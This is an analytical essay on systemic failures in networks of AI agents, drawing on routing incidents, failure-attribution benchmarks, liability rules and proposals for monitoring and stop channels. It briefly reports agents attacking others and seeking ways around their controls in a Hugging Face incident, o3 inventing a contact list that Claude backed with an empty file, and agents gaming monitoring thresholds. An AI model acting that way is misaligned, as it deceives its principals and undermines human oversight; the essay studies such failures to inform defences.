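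How much a refusal helps depends on how the agents are connected. Suppose ten agents each independently refuse to do something harmful nine times out of ten. If the harm requires all ten to pass a task along a chain, it happens once in ten billion attempts. If any one of them can cause it alone, it happens 65% of the time. At Hugging Face, one agent's refusal could not stop the others from attacking, and the quoted agent's reasoning suggests that their decisions were not independent. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, adds that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so a small minority was enough to sustain the attack.

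Finally, agents can invent ways to cause harm. Rekhter and colleagues' specification limits what a router can do, so even a badly configured one fails in familiar ways. OpenAI's agents found channels that their owner had not intended them to use. This difference makes systemic failure more likely. The evidence for it is stronger than for the other differences because the incident affected real companies, but it should be discounted somewhat because OpenAI had weakened the safeguards for the test.

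### Would aligned agents prevent these failures?

An agent is *aligned* if it does what its owner, or people more broadly, would want. Researchers disagree about whether aligning every agent would be enough to prevent systemic failures.

Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that continue regardless of which agents carry out each step. For example, if the person leading a group to a restaurant wanders off, someone else leads and the group still arrives. Changing the whole group's plan may be easier than persuading one member to go elsewhere.

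Critch's main example is a "production web" of companies that automate their management to keep up with competitors. The companies trade faster and faster with each other until people can no longer follow or stop them, and eventually they use up resources that humans need to survive. Critch tells several versions of the story, changing which jobs companies automate first and how banks respond, but the ending stays the same. Competition keeps the process going, so correcting one company would only let another take its place. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as aligning individual systems.

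In the discussion of the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the companies in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because a company aligned with its shareholders would use its profits for their benefit and make sure they had food and air. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board.

Critch replied that the board has told its automated chief executive to stop checking in, because rivals move faster without these check-ins. Every board wants the others to slow down, but they fail to agree. Christiano considers it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its owner satisfied with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants.

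Christiano and Critch also disagreed about the strength of competition. Christiano argued that keeping humans safe costs so little that companies that do so would lose ground very slowly. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of income and one investor saves only 95%. Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only about 31%, which strengthens his argument. Critch answered that small advantages add up, and that each step may be too small to prompt governments to act.

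Carl Shulman, another participant, thought that aligned advisers would warn the few governments powerful enough to force a slowdown. Critch still estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out.

This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and as something owners can lose through a series of steps they approve. Christiano's argument depends on an aligned system warning its owners where those steps lead, and on the owners being able to act on the warning in time. Both agreed that aligned systems would not automatically be good at bargaining.

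In the three-network ring, every router does exactly what its owner wants and the system still fails, but this can't settle the question because routers cannot warn anyone. The truces over the shared codebase favour Christiano's view, but they often came after sabotage, and a late truce might not help in a faster or less reversible conflict. Agrawal and colleagues' result on the off-switch game favours Critch's view, but it assumes that the agents cannot communicate, and Christiano could reply that aligned agents would communicate.

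*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) later treated these problems more systematically. It distinguishes miscoordination between agents with the same goals, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion that others do not want. This classification assumes that risks can arise from how agents interact even if each seems safe by itself, and it does not depend on any claim about perfect alignment.

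Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) claim in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that even "perfect local alignment cannot prevent emergent failure" when feedback, the pattern of connections and collective incentives dominate the agents' behaviour. They call this a hypothesis and leave experiments for later. If interaction dominates, each agent's alignment has little effect almost by definition, so the open question is how often that condition holds.

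*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the narrower result that two agents can do together what neither can do alone only when some action requires two capabilities at once. For example, one agent may be able to read a confidential file but not send anything outside the company, while another can send messages but not read the file. Together they can leak the file, because leaking it requires both capabilities. If each capability depended on just one other, anything the two agents could reach together would already be within reach of one of them.

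In the proof, an agent counts as safe if it is *unable* to do harm. An aligned agent might be able to pass the file on but choose not to, so the result has little bearing on Christiano's position. It does show that a company cannot establish that a group is safe by testing what each member can do alone.

Großmann reviews recent experiments and concludes that alignment does not carry over from individuals to groups. In one, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents, all built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for its models. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that none of these experiments began with perfectly aligned agents, so they cannot show what such agents would do.

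For the agents that companies deploy, small imperfections may matter more than the problems that would remain if every agent were perfect. Großmann argues that rare failures accumulate when people use a system millions of times, and that these failures can spread from one agent to others. An agent that behaves well in 99.99% of its decisions would behave badly in about 100 of every million.

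## Attribution and monitoring in networks of AI agents

When rare failures add up across many agents, someone has to determine which step caused the failure, which party controlled the agent that took it, and who should be held responsible for the harm. Each question needs different evidence. In the AS 7007 incident, operators identified the step that caused the failure within an hour but disagreed about who should be held responsible.

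### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers study what caused a failure using logs of failed runs, in which agents work through a task in numbered steps. An attribution method identifies the decisive step from the log. An early test was the 2025 Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failures according to *DeFA* (2026). It counts a step as decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned failure into success. But *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that people labelled the steps by reading logs, not by rerunning the tasks. It also notes that one method tried on the dataset found the labelled step in only 12.28% of failures in hand-built systems. *AgenTracer* likewise reports that the accuracy of leading reasoning models was generally below 10%.

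*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor with 12,326 failures, gets better labels by creating the failures itself. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the pipeline keeps the run only if the outcome changes from success to failure. This is good evidence that the inserted error caused the failure, but agents behave somewhat randomly, so a few of the runs might have failed anyway.

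*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported some of the strongest results of 2026 with a fairly simple program. The program scores each step by the words and short strings of characters in it, and picks the step with the highest score as the faulty one. It learns the scoring by comparing the faulty step in each training run with the other steps of the same run. The researchers also tested it on naturally occurring failures, including those in TraceElephant, the benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026).

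| Benchmark | Failures | Average steps per failure | Correct step | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro (inserted errors) | 6,257 | 6 | 88.5% | 31.1% |
| CatchBench (natural failures) | 126 | 9 | 37.5% | 11.9% |
| TraceElephant (natural failures) | 218 | 27 | 27.1% | 8.7% |

The first row averages over agent frameworks, the software in which the agents run. If every failure counts equally, the figure is 90.9%.

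Natural failures are harder to trace partly because the runs are longer, but inserted errors may also be unusually easy to spot. When Duan and colleagues removed the task description and masked the content words, the program still found 86.8% of the inserted errors, so it may be recognising the style of the inserted text. It also did much worse on frameworks that were not in its training data. With every failure weighted equally, it found 49.0% of the errors in those frameworks, while always naming the last step would have found 49.4%.

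The results on natural failures may understate what is possible, because the comparison included only three general-purpose language models, all of them older open ones. One of these, Qwen2.5-14B, reached 23.9% on TraceElephant without special training. For now, such tools are more useful for making a shortlist than for assigning blame. On CatchBench, the program's top three candidates included the labelled step 77.8% of the time.

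Experts also disagree about which steps are faulty. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experienced engineers independently mark the faulty steps in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three agreed on only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one of the paper's examples, the agents start by writing code. An analyst who expects them to begin with a web search considers this a mistake, while another considers it reasonable.

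In and colleagues conclude that language models are much better at attribution than earlier tests suggested. When they ran each model three times and ranked the steps by how often it named them, the rankings matched the engineers' far better than chance. But ranking several plausible steps is easier than naming one. Agreement with experts also does not show that a step caused the failure. To show that, researchers would have to correct the step and run the task again.

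### When no single step is decisive

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states the usual definition formally. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ be the failed run, and let τ<sub>i</sub> be the run that would have followed if the agent at step *i* had acted correctly. Step *i* is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ<sub>i</sub>) = 0.

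When several steps meet this condition, benchmarks choose the earliest by convention. This is sensible for debugging because an early correction saves the most work, but being first does not make an agent more responsible than the others.

The definition breaks down in different ways when a failure comes from an interaction. In the ring of three networks with conflicting preferences, all three rankings are decisive, and the earliest is the one an operator happened to configure first.

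In Huang and colleagues' simulation of shared computing power, no single agent can prevent the overload by asking for less. If one of the five agents asks for the minimum of two units and the other four ask for eight each, the total is 34, still more than the 20 available. At least four agents would have to cut their requests, and any four would do. A test that changed one agent's request at a time would therefore find none of them responsible.

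Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this *diffuse causation* in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They distinguish it from cases where the log is incomplete and cases where the log is complete but the decisive step is hard to recognise. Better records and better tools can help with those, but a failure with diffuse causation can only be attributed to the participating agents as a group. Investigators should therefore test changes to groups of agents and to their shared rules, as well as to single steps. In the computing example, limiting each agent to four units would have been enough to prevent the overload.

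### Identifying the party behind an agent

Even if investigators know which agent acted, they may not know whose it was. Reid and colleagues describe agents that act through an account shared by several people, and agents that serve many users without recording who requested each task. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners.

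The basic remedy is an *agent identifier*, which links an agent to the person or company responsible for it. Each running copy needs its own identifier, since a company may run thousands of copies of one agent with different instructions. AS numbers do a similar job in routing, where registries issue them and record who holds them. Agents have no equivalent registry. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for agent identifiers are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents, but nobody does this for agents that people run themselves.

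An identifier shows who is behind an agent, but showing what the agent may do requires a record of delegation, in which each party states the authority it is passing on. Suppose a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $10,000 on servers by Friday. The agent hires a broker's agent to arrange delivery and gives it a limit of $1,000. Each record carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the broker's agent tries to spend $3,000, the seller can follow the chain of records, see that the limit is $1,000 and refuse. If the seller accepts anyway, the records show that the broker's agent exceeded its authority and that the seller could have known.

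An agent's spending limit has to be checked at the moment of purchase. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. The AWS outage also began with a system relying on an outdated check.

When agents from different companies interact, each company logs only its own side. Reid and colleagues propose that every participant sign the records of its own agents' actions and that a shared, tamper-evident log link these records. In the May 2025 routing incident, signed records of who added each attribute could have shown whether Starcloud or Hutchison added the corrupt one. But a signature proves only that a party vouches for a record, which may still be false.

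Some of this is already in use for payments. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that tells the shop and the banks when an agent, not the cardholder, is making a purchase. Outside payments, withdrawing an identifier is still a problem because, without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that it is no longer valid. Existing systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

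### Who answers for the harm

The law generally does not treat AI agents as persons, so a victim has to bring a claim against a person or company. For negligence, the victim must normally show that the defendant was careless and that the harm would not have happened without that carelessness. The second requirement resembles the benchmarks' definition of a decisive step, and it has the same problem when several agents cause harm together.

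Courts have made exceptions to the rule that a plaintiff must prove which defendant caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could establish whose shot had hit him. The court held both liable unless one could prove that he was not the cause. Both hunters had been careless, however, so the case offers little help where each company gave its agent reasonable instructions and only the combination did harm.

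The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The victim must still prove that a product was defective, though courts may presume this in some cases. The directive protects individuals but not businesses, and it does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a market disrupted by agents. Reid and colleagues leave the legal analysis to lawyers, but observe that regulators and courts have yet to work out how to apply many general rules to agents.

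The simplest approach, which resembles ACMA's view of the Optus outage, is to hold each party responsible for the configuration it controls. This gives companies a reason to examine their defaults, and investigators can usually find out who controlled a setting. However, control of an agent is often divided among one company that trains the model, another that supplies default tools and permissions, and a third that writes the instructions. The approach also does not settle cases like the three-network ring.

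Joint responsibility makes all the participants liable for the harm, so the victim does not have to identify one culprit. But it can give each participant too little reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a conflict between three companies' agents would cause $90,000 of harm, and any one company could prevent it for $40,000. If they share liability equally, a company that acts alone spends $40,000 to save itself $30,000. All three would save money by splitting the cost of prevention, at about $13,300 each, but they would have to know about the conflict in advance and agree to the split.

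A third option is to place duties on whoever runs the shared infrastructure, such as a marketplace or payment system. The operator may be the only party that can see the whole pattern, and it can impose a limit on everyone at once. In the example, an operator liable for the full $90,000 would have good reason to spend the $40,000. However, participants may take less care if the operator pays for their mistakes, and agents on the open internet may share no operator.

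These approaches work best in combination. It is sensible to start by assigning responsibility to whoever controls the configuration, because this gives the party that can correct a known fault a reason to do so. Operators should have duties to keep logs, set limits and warn participants, since nobody else can do these things for the whole system. Joint responsibility suits the remaining cases, in which many parties contributed to the harm, especially among companies that accepted it by contract when joining a platform. Such a contract cannot take away the rights of outsiders who are harmed.

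### Three tiers of deployment

Whether anyone can impose such duties depends on where the agents operate. In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers according to the rules that bind all the agents involved.

| Tier | Who sets common rules | Examples of controls | Gaps that the report admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation that governs every agent | Fixed message formats, complete logs, limits on sub-agents | No adequate method of testing whole systems; little data on internal failures |
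| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform | Shared identifiers, signed logs, joint tests, automatic pauses | Incompatible standards among suppliers; no established setting for joint tests |
| Open environments | Nobody; some participants adopt voluntary standards | Narrow permissions, distrust of unknown agents, signed tools | No trusted issuer of identifiers; no way to halt a failure across platforms |

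Within one organisation, the report particularly emphasises fixed message formats. If an agent must enter a departure airport in a form, for example, an empty field shows that the information is missing. With free text, the receiving agent may guess the missing information. Reid and colleagues also suggest adding known errors to the work human reviewers check, to measure how many they catch when busy.

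A case from the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, shows why shared files need a record of where they came from. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake, but a note of who had created the file, and from what, would have exposed it.

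A company can leave the first tier without noticing. If a customer uses an agent to contact the company's service agent, the system now includes an agent the company doesn't control.

In the second tier, participants can agree on what terms such as "authorise payment" mean, test their agents together and allow a cooling-off period before large purchases become final. The platform can slow or pause trading when it detects a dangerous pattern. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact triggers so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them.

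In the open tier, an organisation can either restrict its agent to a few harmless actions or give it more freedom and join voluntary systems for identity and reputation. Those systems are still immature, and an agent could use many false identities to give itself good reviews (a *Sybil attack*).

BGP falls between the tiers, because no authority enforces the export rule but every network has a registered number.

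The Australian report describes possible controls but does not show that they work. Reid and colleagues say their selection is incomplete, and they do not tell organisations which controls to adopt. Many of the failures they describe come from simulations. In the companies they consulted in mid-2026, systems deliberately built from several cooperating agents were still rare, so there was little practical experience to draw on.

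### What population-level monitoring would measure

A company that watches only its own agents may miss a pattern that is obvious across thousands of agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that platforms look for simultaneous price changes, linked sequences of bids and mass switching between suppliers.

Correlated actions are easier to detect in a large population than in a small one. Suppose that *N* agents each take some action in a given hour with probability *p*, and that the correlation between any two agents' actions is ρ. The number of agents that act in an hour then has variance

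*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

If each of 1,000 agents has a 2% chance of acting in a given hour, an average of 20 act each hour. If they act independently, the standard deviation is about 4.4, and an hour in which 50 agents act is almost impossible. If the correlation between any two agents is just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to 14.7, and 50 is about two standard deviations above the average. A company that observes only one or two agents could not detect such a weak correlation. But the measure doesn't show why the agents act together. They may be colluding, making the same mistake or responding sensibly to the same price cut.

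Message volume is simpler to record, and is most informative when compared with the useful work that results. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, there were about 20,500 requests for every one the system accepted. A sudden rise in this ratio would reveal an overload even if total traffic were also growing for ordinary reasons. Monitoring volume cannot reveal a bad but stable outcome, such as the agents' equivalent of a BGP wedgie.

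A monitor can measure how concentrated a network is on one model by squaring each model's share of the agents and adding the results. If three models have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the total is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, which is the chance that two agents picked at random use the same model. However, different models can still make the same errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A monitor should therefore give the models the same test cases and compare their mistakes. It should also count shared prompts, tools and default settings.

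### A route collector for agents

Someone would have to gather data from many companies to calculate such figures. Route collectors do this for BGP, but it is harder to do for agents. A BGP announcement is meant for other networks to see and pass on, whereas a message between agents may contain a customer's medical details or the most a company is willing to pay.

The most useful contributors would be marketplaces, payment companies, model providers and the operators of tool directories, since each sees the agents of many owners. Companies that run agents could add records of direct exchanges that pass through none of these. A collector would need at least:

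- the time and type of each action, such as a bid, a payment or a call to a tool
- a code for each agent that hides its name but stays the same over time
- the model and version it uses
- a reference to the delegation record
- whether the action succeeded

Measuring correlation, volume or concentration would not require the text of the messages. But even records without that text can be sensitive. A list of a manufacturer's purchases could reveal a new product, and an identifying code that stays the same may be easy to match to a person who uses an agent every day. Data protection law restricts the sharing of personal data, and contracts often forbid companies to disclose their partners' business. Competition law is another obstacle, because a feed of rivals' current prices could help sellers collude.

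One way around this is to share patterns instead of records. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection together without sharing customer data. An agent collector could similarly publish only totals, after a delay, and leave out groups small enough to identify a company. But totals would not show the order of individual messages, which Madory's analysis of the Venezuelan leak depended on. Contributors could keep the detailed, signed records themselves and release them to investigators after a serious incident, under rules agreed in advance.

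Coverage would be incomplete, as it is for BGP. It would miss agents that people run privately and anyone with something to hide. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that open environments have no natural vantage point and nobody to maintain the equipment. Monitoring could still start with public data. They cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on public servers that offer tools to agents, which found that the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

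### Which routing remedies carry over

Rate limits carry over best to networks of AI agents. BGP's suggested interval would have cut each program's requests in Anthropic's job queue by a factor of 900, from 30 a second to one every 30 seconds. Unlike the ARPANET's limit, a limit for agents has to cover forwarded messages too. It should also apply per owner rather than per agent, because an owner could otherwise get around it by starting more agents.

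*Staggered defaults* would help with moderate shocks. Suppose 90 machines each disconnect when their load exceeds 100. A load of 120 on each machine disconnects them all. If their limits are instead spread evenly between 100 and 200, the same load disconnects about 18. A load above 200 still disconnects them all, and the higher limits are safe only for machines with enough capacity. Agents can easily apply the same idea by waiting a random time before retrying. However, agents with different settings may treat the same request inconsistently, as routers did with route flap damping.

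*Staged rollout* means giving a change to a few machines before the rest. It could have limited the CenturyLink outage, in which a bad firewall rule reached many routers at once. It should be easier with agents, because one company can often control the release of a model to all its users. But a small trial can miss failures that arise only when updated agents interact. If 1% of agents have the update and agents meet at random, about one meeting in 10,000 is between two updated agents. Developers should also test groups in which every agent has the new version.

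*Separate management channels*, which would have helped BBN and Optus, are at least as important for agents as for routers. An agent's owner needs a way to stop it without relying on that agent or others to pass the command along. The stop command should also reach any sub-agents the agent has started. Reid and colleagues add that sub-agents should shut down after a set time in case the command never arrives. Agents must also be unable to change this channel because, unlike routers, they may look for ways around their controls, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

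*Incident reports* could in principle work for networks of AI agents too, but AI companies have less reason to write them than network operators do. Other networks can often see a routing failure, so an operator gains little by staying silent about it. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents mostly contain failures that have already become public, while companies find subtler ones internally and don't disclose them. Platforms could require participants to report these in confidence. To be as useful as Rosen's account of the ARPANET or Cloudflare's account of its 2026 leak, a report should include the configuration and a timeline.

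### Cost, false alarms and concentrated power

All this monitoring costs money, and much of the benefit goes to others. Routing security spread slowly for the same reason. Human investigation is especially expensive. Engineers in the study by In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes to investigate each of the longer runs, so a company with 1,000 such failures a day would need more than 500 hours of expert work every day. But companies need not investigate every failure. They already keep many of the basic records, automatic tools can produce shortlists, and people can concentrate on cases with serious consequences. A platform can also make logging a condition of entry, which no one could do for the whole internet, although that would not help with agents outside any platform.

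False alarms are a more serious objection to automatic pauses than to monitoring itself. As with BGP anomalies, even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. Pausing a market by mistake could stop thousands of legitimate purchases, and an attacker might trigger a pause on purpose. People also stop paying attention to alarms that are usually wrong. Reid and colleagues propose a graduated response that slows activity before stopping it. An alarm might first trigger a delay of a few seconds, then lower rate limits, and then a pause only if the pattern continues. This reduces the harm from most mistakes, but it gives a fast failure more time to spread.

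The operator of such a system would also gain a great deal of power. It could study its competitors' customers, favour its own agents, or exclude a rival and call it a safety measure. Hidden triggers make abuse harder to detect. Reid and colleagues also find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a system that spans several platforms.

Routing provides a partial answer, because RouteViews and RIPE NCC's collectors are separate, publish their data and cannot block a route. Outsiders can compare them, and a network that distrusts one can send its data to the other. Agent monitoring could likewise begin with several independent collectors that have no power to stop anything. Each platform would keep the power to pause its own market under published rules, and an outside body would review each pause afterwards. The reviewers could see any triggers hidden from participants.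 This arrangement would respond more slowly to a failure that crossed several platforms, since their operators would have to coordinate. But until detectors have a record of reliable performance, it is safer than giving one organisation the power to halt everyone's agents.
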